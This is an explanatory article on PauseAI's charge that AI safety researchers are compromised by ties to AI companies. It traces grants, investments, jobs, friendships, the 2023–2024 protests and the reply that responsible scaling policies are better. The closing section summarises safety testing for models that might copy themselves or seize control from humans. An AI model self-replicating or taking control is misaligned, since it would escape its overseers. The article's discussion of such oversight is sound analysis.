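# PauseAI's criticism of the AI safety field's ties to AI companies

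## How the AI safety field and the AI companies became connected, to spring 2023

PauseAI is an activist movement that campaigns for a global halt to building more powerful artificial intelligence until its developers can show that it is safe. Joep Meindertsma founded the international group in the Netherlands in 2023. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organization, PauseAI US, and has directed much of her criticism at people who share her fear of AI. She argues that people who work on AI safety are tied to the AI companies through funders, jobs and friendships, and so cannot judge the companies fairly. Many of them disagree, including some who work at the companies. The ties are documented, and the people involved disclosed several of the most important ones years before PauseAI existed.

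The AI safety field consists of the researchers, funders and organizations that work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Much of its early money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The frontier AI companies, or "labs", build the most capable models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the most relevant here.

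The AI safety field and the AI companies developed together. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, begins its history in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first aimed to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, but the institute turned to the dangers in 2005. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, two researchers who worried about AI risk, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were at the founding dinner. Each later led OpenAI's safety team for a time.

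### Why the work went inside the companies

Elmore gives a fairly sympathetic account of how this happened. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled that when people in AI safety discussed public campaigning, they used to say that ordinary people did not understand the issue, and that a politician who heard about it would think you were crazy and you would lose whatever influence you had. The remaining options were to try to solve the technical problem yourself or to try to influence the people building AI.

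Safety researchers also had more hopeful reasons to work at AI companies. Campos and Schiff write that around 2015, influence in the field shifted from Yudkowsky's circle toward effective altruists who thought the technical problem was less hopeless and expected AI to improve gradually. If AI does improve gradually, a safety researcher learns most by working on the best current models, which the companies have. Someone who expects a sudden leap to superhuman AI, and no workable method for controlling it, has much less reason to work there.

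Many also feared that opposition would backfire. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that wanted the field to reconsider, sets out the case against a slowdown as the blogger Scott Alexander had put it. On this view, efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless companies would develop advanced AI first. This argument makes it seem prudent to hold back from opposing a careful company. It also suits people who work for one, though that does not make it wrong.

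Alexander still found these social ties odd. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, an August 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he imagined Exxon and Greenpeace as two branches of one "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties, and wrote that AI safety worked like this. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from AI Impacts, offered a further explanation. It argued that safety researchers and the people advancing AI both want a technological utopia that AI will help to build, while oil executives and environmentalists share no such goal.

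Activists call this way of seeking change from within institutions the inside game, and putting public pressure on those institutions the outside game. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the field has historically preferred the inside game, working mostly behind the scenes.

### The grant to OpenAI

The clearest statement of the inside strategy is a grant write-up by Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the foundation that Holden Karnofsky started with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation quickly became the field's main funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join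 OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy said it expected the benefit to come mainly from the partnership, rather than from what the money paid for. It wanted to be close to a company that was advancing the state of the art, employed top researchers and was explicitly trying to build transformative AI. It thought this closeness would give safety work more legitimacy and better career prospects, and help it form relationships with leading researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy also said how it would later judge the partnership, including by whether it had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

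At the end of the same page, under the heading "Relationship disclosures", Open Philanthropy reported that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the organizations that best fit its criteria "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". The page does not name those advisors, so readers cannot tell whether Amodei and Christiano helped to make that judgment about their own employer. OpenAI staff also reviewed the page before publication. These ties were public six years before anyone protested about them, and they do not show that the $30 million grant was a mistake.

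The grant drew immediate objections. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the sum was not meaningful to OpenAI, then OpenAI was getting something other than money, most obviously the foundation's endorsement of it as a safety venture.

A harsher complaint is that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology Open Philanthropy feared. Campos and Schiff report that defenders think OpenAI would otherwise have raised the $30 million elsewhere or raised funds a little earlier. In the defenders' view, AI would have advanced at much the same pace, and Open Philanthropy would have had less say. This is a version of the counterfactual argument made throughout the dispute, that someone would build the dangerous technology anyway, so it is better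 that careful people take part. But if OpenAI had little need for the money, it is less obvious why the grant would have bought influence. Hoffman's suggestion about endorsement is one possible explanation. The defense does not address that endorsement, since another donor could have replaced the money but not the approval of the field's largest funder.

OpenAI listed Karnofsky among its directors in early 2018, and he served until 2021.

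### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic at the start of 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. Dario became chief executive and Daniela president.

Anthropic (2021) announced its first investment round, of $124 million, on May 28, 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In 2022, Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million and named Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Bankman-Fried was also a prominent backer of efforts to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

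Anthropic's announcements give totals and investors' names but not how much each one invested. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that FTX invested $500 million. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its stake sold for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers.

The second round alone exceeded everything Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risk up to 2023. Moskovitz, a founder of Open Philanthropy whose fortune funded those grants, had also become a shareholder in Anthropic, a company his grantees might need to criticize. An investor can hold such a stake and still fund the company's critics, but anyone Open Philanthropy funded to study Anthropic could learn of his investment from the company's own website.

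### A marriage and a job board

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, and he described the resulting conflict of interest most fully when he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking and that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

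A reader asked Karnofsky whether he worried about personally losing a lot of money if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell or give away all her shares. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. Even without the shares, he "could still not claim impartiality", because he was married to her. As evidence against bias, he noted that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he believed the policies he favored would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. He did not expect this to reassure everyone. The disclosure is unusually complete, but the fullest version came seven years after the engagement appeared on the grant page. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

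Jobs were a more ordinary link and reached many more people. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice in the effective altruist tradition, runs a job board sorted by problem area. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* reprints a letter in which a critic pointed out to the nonprofit's staff that the board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. The critic argued that both companies were driving a race to build more capable systems and that the board did not warn applicants about this. The critic added that some of the posts looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work.

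80,000 Hours has answered that a listing on its job board is not an endorsement of the employer. It says the board exists to show people where they can do useful work or gain experience, sometimes at organizations whose mission 80,000 Hours staff dislike. In 2024 it limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety roles. The distinction between a role and an employer is reasonable, but it is hard for a newcomer to make when a company's name appears under the heading "AI safety".

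### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the main premise of the inside game, that nobody outside would listen, looked doubtful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it. A one-sentence statement published on May 30 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI's Sam Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed this one, which did not ask them to stop any of their work.

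On April 3 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69% were in favor. In the question, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause. In a separate poll, YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% in favor and 19% to 23% against.

Citing a thousand experts in a poll question encourages people to agree, so Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist think tank, ran its own version of the poll that April with 2,444 adults. It referred only to "some" technology leaders and explained that others disagreed. It found 51% in support and 25% opposed. The more neutral wording may explain the lower support, although one of YouGov's versions also included a short opposing statement and still found 60% support.

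So the public was reachable, but it is harder to say how much it would support. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and only 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction. More people expected good from AI than harm, by 48% to 31%. The think tank cautioned that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal. Respondents had also answered a question about a six-month pause, a much smaller request than the open-ended global halt that PauseAI was about to call for.

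Meindertsma, a 31-year-old from Utrecht, had followed AI for a couple of years before ChatGPT alarmed him (Meaker, *Safety First*, 2023). He put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in May 2023 (PauseAI, *About Us*). The Future of Life Institute's letter inspired the name (Fortune, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). PauseAI held its first protest on May 23 at Microsoft's offices in Brussels. It said it chose the site because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and it called on governments to hold a summit on AI risk and to pause development (PauseAI, 2023).

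Elmore came from effective altruism, the movement that had built the field. She had a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she organized effective altruist groups from 2014 to 2020. She then researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, the think tank that repeated the YouGov poll. She had not worked on AI before the letter. The polls that followed persuaded her that the old reason for avoiding the public no longer held, and she left her job to campaign for a moratorium. That July, Elmore (2023) wrote that people in AI safety were "biased against political advocacy".

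Her funding request on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, asked for $85,000 to cover six months. She argued that AI safety had no equivalent of the average environmentalist, who is not an expert but understands the main issue and votes on it. In her view, such people could take up the message "Pause until it's safe" but not the technical problem of alignment. She conceded that she lacked expertise in machine learning, and she took seriously the objection that better algorithms might accumulate unused during a pause on computing power, causing AI to leap forward when the pause ended. Her only other funding then was a one-time gift to cover two months of expenses and a public appeal she had just launched.

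Elmore proposed to stay close to the groups working from the inside and to supply the popular support their policy work needed, so the request does not read like a break with them. She told The Inside View that they were less interested than she had expected, and by early 2024 she was incorporating PauseAI US to do the work herself.

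## Elmore's argument about money, jobs and friendships, 2023 to early 2024

In September 2023, Elmore published an essay arguing that people who wanted a pause should take their case to the public. Most of it explains why public campaigns work, with examples from the abolition of slavery to Mothers Against Drunk Driving. She spends only a few sentences accusing her own side of being too close to the AI companies, but her later criticism builds on that accusation.

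Elmore thought the AI safety field was using only half of the methods open to it. She had come from animal welfare, where negotiating with companies (the inside game) and putting public pressure on them (the outside game) support each other. The Humane League, a charity, negotiates with food companies over issues like cage sizes and also holds protests. More radical groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a factory farm at night, take some of the animals and film the rest. Food companies have a reason to deal with the moderates because the alternative is worse. AI safety had plenty of people who wanted to negotiate, but an AI company that turned them down had little to fear.

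She then warned of capture, in which people who are supposed to check an industry come to serve its interests, knowingly or not. The industry could capture the field, she wrote, if people spent their time inside the industry or ended up "depending on it for a paycheck". She thought the field was already too friendly to several ideas that suited the companies, including that AI is safe enough to build because earlier technologies turned out well, and that only the companies' own technology can solve alignment. She also objected to the idea that the best way to work on alignment is to cooperate with the companies in return for access to their models. Based on private conversations, she attributed that approach to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested companies' models for dangerous abilities.

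People can reach these beliefs without a company's influence, so a belief that suits the companies did not necessarily come from them. For example, someone who expects AI to improve gradually has a good reason to want access to the newest models.

Elmore also predicted that if the field carried on as it was, the companies would control what the public heard about AI. The field would keep helping the companies but gain much less influence in return than it hoped, because they did not need its help. It would leave alignment to companies that were racing each other. A pause might also become impossible, as AI turned into a partisan issue and people came to like using it. These predictions are easier to check than the charge of capture, but they could come true even if that charge is false, because commercial pressure can leave a safety team powerless however independent its members are.

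Elmore's view hardened quickly. In July 2023 she wrote that the field's relationships with the companies were "worth maintaining", so long as somebody else took the outside position. In September she described capture as a risk and also discussed, on the podcast The Filan Cabinet (2023), how effective altruists relate to AI labs. By early 2024 she was telling The Inside View that the companies had "captured the people who cared about it".

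### Money

The argument about money is the least developed of the three in these early texts. If a funder values good relations with AI companies, it may hesitate to pay for campaigns against them, and groups that need its money may learn not to propose any. Elmore's evidence is mostly her own experience. When she applied to Manifund in July 2023, her applications elsewhere had not yet succeeded. Two years later, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts she started in 2022, she complained of influential effective altruists "denying my grant applications bc protests aren't to their tastes".

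Elmore did not name the funders there or quote their reasons. A funder might dislike protest without wanting to protect AI companies, and might dislike protests outside a slaughterhouse just as much. Her argument works only if closeness to the companies contributed to the funders' dislike of protest.

Funders also had a legal reason to hold back, since American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Elmore worried that her request fell outside Manifund's scope because it involved political advocacy, and she rewrote it to include only activities that a charity can fund.

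After Elmore's first protest, held at Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023, an Open Philanthropy employee said publicly that the foundation was keen to support advocacy but had taken a while to hire people who understood the opportunities. It had already funded AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy writer Sam Hammond. A critic replied that people could see that Open Philanthropy was not funding some of the main advocacy groups but did not know why. The employee conceded that the foundation had published less of its thinking than would be ideal, and partly blamed an increasingly adversarial environment.

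Speaking personally, the employee was unsure about Elmore and PauseAI. The employee thought it was good to hand out copies of a research paper to Meta's staff and to make the public aware of the danger. But the employee also thought that a call for a pause might backfire with the experts whom policymakers trust, and that these activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. The employee was "very, very nervous" about winning short-term victories with bad arguments.

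Those worries are about accuracy and skill, but another of the employee's remarks comes closer to what Elmore suspected. ControlAI, a different campaign group, had attacked the companies' voluntary safety commitments as harmful. The employee would have preferred it to call them insufficient, because harsher criticism might discourage companies from making any. That is sensible if the commitments are valuable, though a funder that had grown too deferential might say the same thing. Stronger evidence would be a case in which Open Philanthropy rejected a skilled and accurate campaigner for targeting a company, but neither side of the exchange produced one.

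### Jobs

Elmore had better evidence about jobs and access. When she began asking about a pause in 2023, several people told her they were afraid to do things the AI companies disliked. She reported that they feared the companies would stop cooperating with their own organization or with ARC, which needed a company's permission to test its models. She asked how good such tests could be if the testers had to avoid annoying the companies.

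She returned to the subject that October with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, in jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Asked what stood in the way of advocacy, she said the biggest obstacle was probably people's belief that it would hurt their job prospects. She said she had no idea whether it would, but suspected that people overestimated the risk, or found it convenient to believe in because they had other reasons for not wanting to change their minds.

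Miles called this "straightforward cowardice". He granted that someone might keep quiet to stay involved in decisions, but this sounded to him like an after-the-fact justification. He thought no company would fire people for saying what they believed, so they should say it. If he was right, fear kept people quiet without the companies having to punish anyone, though the fear may also have been an excuse, as Elmore suspected.

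Elmore gave her fullest account of how a job might change a person's thinking in *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, a February 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. By her estimate, company staff earned between $300,000 and $1 million a year. The AI safety field had treated the safety staff among them as heroes, at least until a pause became a realistic option. They also enjoyed the work, because building and testing models gives a feeling of progress that years of theoretical research had not given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Elmore did not think loving such a job made anyone bad, but she counted the enjoyment among the "corrupting factors" because it made the alternatives easy to dismiss.

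She suspected that this had shaped what the field regarded as safety research. Filan had listed a related topic for his interview with her, the field's shift from proving things about alignment to experimenting with models. She told The Inside View that it seemed "very convenient" that people now believed the way to make AI safe was to build it and then test it. She also said, without giving figures, that many people the field had trained in alignment, partly with effective altruist money, went on to jobs making models more capable.

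Elmore's most specific evidence is that, after the open letter of March 2023, some safety staff at the companies suddenly gave much lower estimates of the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. They said that working with the real experts had shown them the problem was less serious than people claimed. Elmore found the timing suspicious. She asked why, if they had learned this on the job, they had not rushed to tell everyone when they started.

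It is a fair question, but Elmore had seen this in only "a couple cases" and did not know many people in such jobs. She also thought much of the earlier pessimism had been for show, to prove how seriously people took the issue. If so, the staff may have changed what they said more than what they thought. In the same interview she said that many of the company safety staff she knew were more positive about a pause than she had expected, which is evidence against the idea that the companies had captured them all.

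### Friendships

Elmore asked listeners of The Inside View to imagine that climate activists and oil executives "all hung out together and dated and went to parties". Scott Alexander had made much the same comparison in 2022, using Exxon and Greenpeace. Elmore used it mainly to argue that ordinary people could not understand why anyone who thought AI might kill everyone would be so close to the people building it, and so they concluded that the danger could not be serious.

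She also described how social ties discouraged criticism. After the March 2023 letter, many people reacted to the idea of a pause with what she called shaming, as if only an outsider could think it was a good idea. Later, people from safety organizations privately asked her to be less confrontational, because another group they wanted to succeed needed good relations with the companies. They did not necessarily disagree with her about a pause. Some suggested waiting until an AI accident had frightened the public and made campaigning easier.

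In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Elmore was dismayed to see safety researchers there join other staff in posting the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". One of them told her they had signed the staff letter because, if everyone moved to Microsoft, as then seemed possible, Microsoft would need a safety team too. She half accepted this as a reason to sign, but not as a reason to show affection for Altman publicly when the board might have removed him over safety.

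These episodes suggest that loyalty has some effect, but friendships are also a source of information. Much of what Elmore knew about the companies came from people who worked there, and she told donors on Manifund that she could ask leading AI safety experts about questions beyond her own expertise. A movement with no friends inside the companies would have heard fewer of these stories.

### Selection, silence and changed belief

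"Capture" can mean at least three things: the companies may attract people who were never very worried, employ worried people who keep quiet, or change what their employees believe. Elmore moves between these claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Selection can fill the companies with less worried people without anyone changing their mind, because people who think it is acceptable to build advanced AI take the jobs and people who disagree stay away. To show this, a researcher would compare the earlier statements of people who accepted company jobs with those of people who turned them down.

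People may also join AI companies for reasons unrelated to their opinions. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, guessed that the fund's shortage of money was sending more researchers to Anthropic. The manager knew of people interviewing for teams that made Anthropic's models more capable because they wanted a job near safety with at least some security. The fund was "basically the only funder" of independent alignment research, and the manager strongly suspected that a good fraction of the applicants it had to turn away would be less likely to join a company if the fund could pay them. The manager had turned down an offer from Anthropic. On this account, people join the companies because few others will pay them. This explanation is more innocent than Elmore's, but it still has them depending on the industry for a paycheck, which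 was her original worry.

If people were keeping silent, what they say in public would differ from what they say in anonymous surveys or after they leave. The early evidence is strongest for this kind of silence. The people who told Elmore they were afraid of upsetting the companies were describing their own silence, although she reports them anonymously and they may not be typical. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a reply to Elmore in June 2025 that he had struggled with courage, especially while at OpenAI. He added that peer pressure, money and status have strong effects, "including on people who think they are unaffected".

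It is hardest to establish that people's beliefs changed. A researcher would need to record the same people's estimates before and after they joined a company, and compare them with the estimates of similar people who stayed outside. Even a clear difference could mean that the insiders had learned something true. It would help to know whether their views changed when new evidence arrived or when the company's interests changed. Elmore's question about the timing of the lower estimates is a rough version of this test, but she had only a couple of cases.

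### Reasons that have little to do with the companies

Miles offered a different explanation of why the field avoided activism. He said people drawn to AI safety had trained themselves to reason carefully about questions that most people get wrong, and he compared this to making computer chips in a clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin the product. Politics felt to him like mud wrestling. He feared that if you phrase a claim to persuade people, you may forget why you phrased it that way and come to believe the distorted version. His sign at the Meta protest said "Careful Now", partly because he could think of few other messages that he fully endorsed and that were short enough to fit.

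This dislike would exist even if no AI company had ever hired a safety researcher, but it may still be a bias. One reader who recommended the dialogue on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, thought that people there were "really selected" for finding advocacy distasteful. Elmore replied to Miles that she cared about accuracy too, and that people could switch between the two ways of talking without losing track of what was true. After the dialogue, she was more convinced that the field's principles and tastes caused much of the resistance, which makes the companies' influence a smaller part of the explanation. A sympathetic reader of her September essay suggested another reason, that researchers preferred interesting technical problems to boring, low-status work on regulation.

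Other people doubted that a pause, or campaigning for one, would help. Miles came to agree that pausing was better than not pausing, but he was not convinced that campaigning for it would help, because political actions so often have the opposite of their intended effect. Nora Belrose, writing in the same debate as Elmore, argued that illegal labs would spring up in countries that paused and rent computing power from countries that had not. These labs would presumably care less about safety than legal ones. Elmore wanted a global pause, which would close that loophole only if every important country joined.

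The AI risk researcher Carl Shulman declined to sign the March 2023 letter. When a reader cited him in 2025 as someone who thought a pause would increase the risk, Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he meant unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not propose. The reader then quoted Shulman as saying that a pause would do more good later, when AI was closer to being dangerous, and that an early voluntary pause could use up the opportunity. In the same remarks, Shulman was much more favorable to a binding agreement among the great powers, but the reader concluded that he would still prefer a global pause later rather than now. Whichever reading is correct, one can assess Shulman's argument about timing without knowing about his friendships.

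### How much to trust an insider

Elmore's argument cannot show that Shulman or Belrose is wrong, because a person with a bad motive can have a good argument, and an argument that anyone can check does not depend on who made it. But outsiders often have to take an insider's word about how a model behaves or how seriously a company treats a warning, and then the insider's motives matter.

Suppose you think an AI company's new model is as likely to be safe as not, and then a safety researcher at the company says it is safe. If she would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, your confidence should rise to 75%. If loyalty or money would lead her to say so 60% of the time when it is false, your confidence should rise only to 60%. These numbers are invented, and the early evidence is too thin to supply real ones, but they show that her statement can be weaker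 evidence and still be worth something. Selection also weakens testimony. If only people who think the work is safe apply for the jobs, ten employees who agree that it is safe provide little more evidence than one.

By the same reasoning, people who speak against their own interests deserve extra weight, such as an employee who calls their employer's model dangerous. Karnofsky had relied on this reasoning when discussing his wife's Anthropic shares.

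The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast pointed out to Elmore that people who campaign for a pause also face social pressure, to take the danger more seriously than anyone else and to want the longest pause. Elmore agreed that the new movement was arguing over its character, and said it was healthy to do so openly.

She also thought activists could change the companies' incentives. She told The Inside View that she knew people at OpenAI who would never have taken the job if it had carried a social stigma. PauseAI was too small to frighten the company, but it might be able to make working there less admired. With that in mind, she was planning to meet OpenAI's employees outside their office at the end of the workday.

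## Protests at company offices and the replies from safety researchers, 2023 and 2024

Elmore's first protest was on September 29, 2023, outside Meta's office in San Francisco, and about 25 people came. PauseAI marks it as "not officially PauseAI" on its list of protests. PauseAI also lists gatherings in May 2023 at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, without naming the organizers.

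Elmore picked Meta because it published the weights of its language models, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safety measures, and the company cannot take the weights back. In her announcement, *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, she asked Meta to stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and accept responsibility for harm its models caused. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carried her press release. An IEEE Spectrum report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, included the opposing view that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy. Meta continued to publish its models' weights.

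One reader objected to Elmore's statement that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". The reader thought existing models were far less dangerous than the ones AI safety people feared, and suggested she criticize the policy for what it would mean for future models.

The next protest, on October 21, 2023, was larger and had less effect. PauseAI and its allies gathered in seven places in six countries, including London, The Hague, Melbourne, Boston and San Francisco, according to *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*. They wanted the British government's coming AI summit to stay focused on safety. Elmore ran the San Francisco event in a park and told The Inside View that it drew less press attention than she had expected. She thought people understood a protest outside a company's building more easily because they could see who was in conflict with whom. She also said turnout had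 stopped growing and she was looking for ways to do more with few protesters.

On February 12, 2024, PauseAI and the group No AGI protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees left work. VentureBeat reported that "dozens" of protesters pleaded with the engineers to quit. They demanded that OpenAI stop developing AGI and end its relationship with the Pentagon. PauseAI would accept AGI once it was safe, but Sam Kirchner, who led No AGI, opposed building it at all. VentureBeat quoted both organizers but nobody from OpenAI.

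Later that year, protesters targeted both governments and AI companies. On May 13, PauseAI supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries to ask governments to regulate the companies and freeze development of new frontier models. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted about 20 people outside a government department in London. Kirchner founded Stop AI with Guido Reichstadter. Both had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore told Fortune that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI focused on OpenAI. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of the group's organizers announced a peaceful sit-in to block the company's entrance gate on October 21. Before the split, Elmore had said that PauseAI should avoid all disruption, although she could see a use for a separate group that performed stunts.

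There seems to be no record of a PauseAI protest at Anthropic's offices in 2023 or 2024. PauseAI's list of protests, which runs to February 2024, includes none. The earliest known protest there is a hunger strike that Reichstadter began on September 1, 2025, after he had left PauseAI (The San Francisco Standard, *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, 2025). The lack of any recorded protest before then is surprising because Anthropic had the closest ties to the AI safety field, though PauseAI had reason enough to go to OpenAI first. Elmore told The Inside View that, apart from the Pentagon issue, she was protesting at OpenAI because it was the leading AI developer.

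### What the protesters said about the Pentagon

The OpenAI protest led to a dispute about Elmore's accuracy. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. A week later, Time reported that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client. Elmore had already planned a general protest, and she made the military work the subject of its "small ask", a specific demand that gives reporters a story, while the "big ask" was always a pause.

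Elmore's press release mistakenly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the company's statement of its mission and principles. Breaking the charter would have been much more serious than what OpenAI had done. She repeated the mistake on The Inside View. The host was uneasy about accusing OpenAI before anyone knew what the Pentagon work was, and Elmore asked whether they should wait when the company deliberately kept such things from them. A listener then told her that OpenAI said it would provide cybersecurity tools and still ruled out weapons. He thought she should object anyway, because a company that meets no resistance to one change may go further with the next.

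When Elmore noticed the "charter" mistake, she spent hours finding the places where she had made it. She added a note to the corrected text and told the protesters' group chat. The organizers' final event page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, refers to the usage policy, marks the correction with an asterisk, and does not mention cybersecurity. It says that if OpenAI could revise its "ethical and safety boundaries" for convenience, nobody could trust them.

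Mikhail Samin, an effective altruist who attended the protest, argued that the corrected message was still misleading. OpenAI was working on open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still prohibited using its products to develop weapons or hurt people. As far as Samin knew, the old policy covered only the public service, so it would not have prevented a separate weapons contract either. He thought people should become keener to join a protest as they learn more about it, but he reported that his housemate lost interest in attending after learning these details. He also reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because they thought OpenAI's work might be helping Israel's military.

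Samin had correctly warned Elmore in late January that readers would take "the Pentagon as a client" to mean help with attacks. After the protest, another commenter concluded that a newcomer would find the flyer significantly misleading. Elmore accepted that she had probably lost touch with how such a reader would understand it. Like the flyer, VentureBeat's coverage of "the militarization of AI" did not say what the work was, while The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* mentioned cybersecurity.

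Elmore was right that her demand did not depend on these details. Someone can reasonably oppose all military work, and OpenAI had dropped a published rule without announcing it. She also openly corrected the "charter" mistake, but her correction left in place the suggestion that OpenAI had betrayed its principles. That suggestion was much weaker given that the document was a set of rules for customers. She later said she would have cut that language if she had been thinking more clearly.

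Samin at first called Elmore's messaging deceptive, but he changed the title of his post after other commenters objected that the word implies intent to mislead. Elmore said she had been busy with logistics and had found his criticism confusing. She thought he was mainly defending cybersecurity work, which made no difference to her because she opposed any work with the military.

Samin also asked effective altruists to create ways to prevent misleading messages, and suggested stronger norms against acting unilaterally. Elmore refused, saying that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organization, did not need the movement's approval and would not submit to its oversight. Her refusal was consistent with her argument about capture, because oversight would have given people she considered too close to the companies a say over protests against those companies. It also left PauseAI US to check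 its own claims, and she planned to have her first employee review everything it published.

The dispute is poor evidence that effective altruists were protecting OpenAI. Samin went to the protest and told his housemate it was fine to protest against OpenAI's reckless actions without supporting the organizers' main message. His complaint is closer to Rob Miles's fear that campaigning makes people careless with the truth.

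### Responsible scaling policies as an alternative

Safety researchers who worked at the AI companies or had close ties to them mostly responded to the proposal for a pause. They said much less about whether money, jobs and friendships had distorted their judgment.

In October 2023, Evan Hubinger published *RSPs are pauses done right*. He disclosed at the top that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), a public commitment to add safeguards, or stop, when models reach stated levels of capability. He welcomed campaigning for a pause because it built public support for regulation, but thought the campaigners had no coherent policy to offer.

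Hubinger's alternative depends on two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. Hubinger thought careful researchers could already measure this reliably. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would try, and nobody yet knew how to do that well. In his plan, companies would first promise to stop at certain levels of capability, and governments would then turn those promises into law. By the time a model might be able to seize control from humans, its developer would have to understand the model's inner workings well enough to show that it was safe, or stop until it could.

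Hubinger argued that companies would accept responsible scaling policies (RSPs) more readily than an immediate pause, because RSPs threatened only profits they had not yet made. He also argued that governments find it easier to regulate a reckless 20% of an industry when the other 80% has already agreed to a standard. He told supporters of a pause that if they knew what would justify ending it, they should campaign to put that condition into RSPs. If they had no such condition, he said, they wanted a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for now.

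This reply addresses only the merits of a pause. Yet the charge of capture matters a great deal to Hubinger's plan, because somebody has to decide that a model has failed a test, and a company's own safety team may be reluctant to do so. Hubinger suggested outside auditors, but they would help only if they did not need the company's goodwill, and Elmore worried that the Alignment Research Center did need it.

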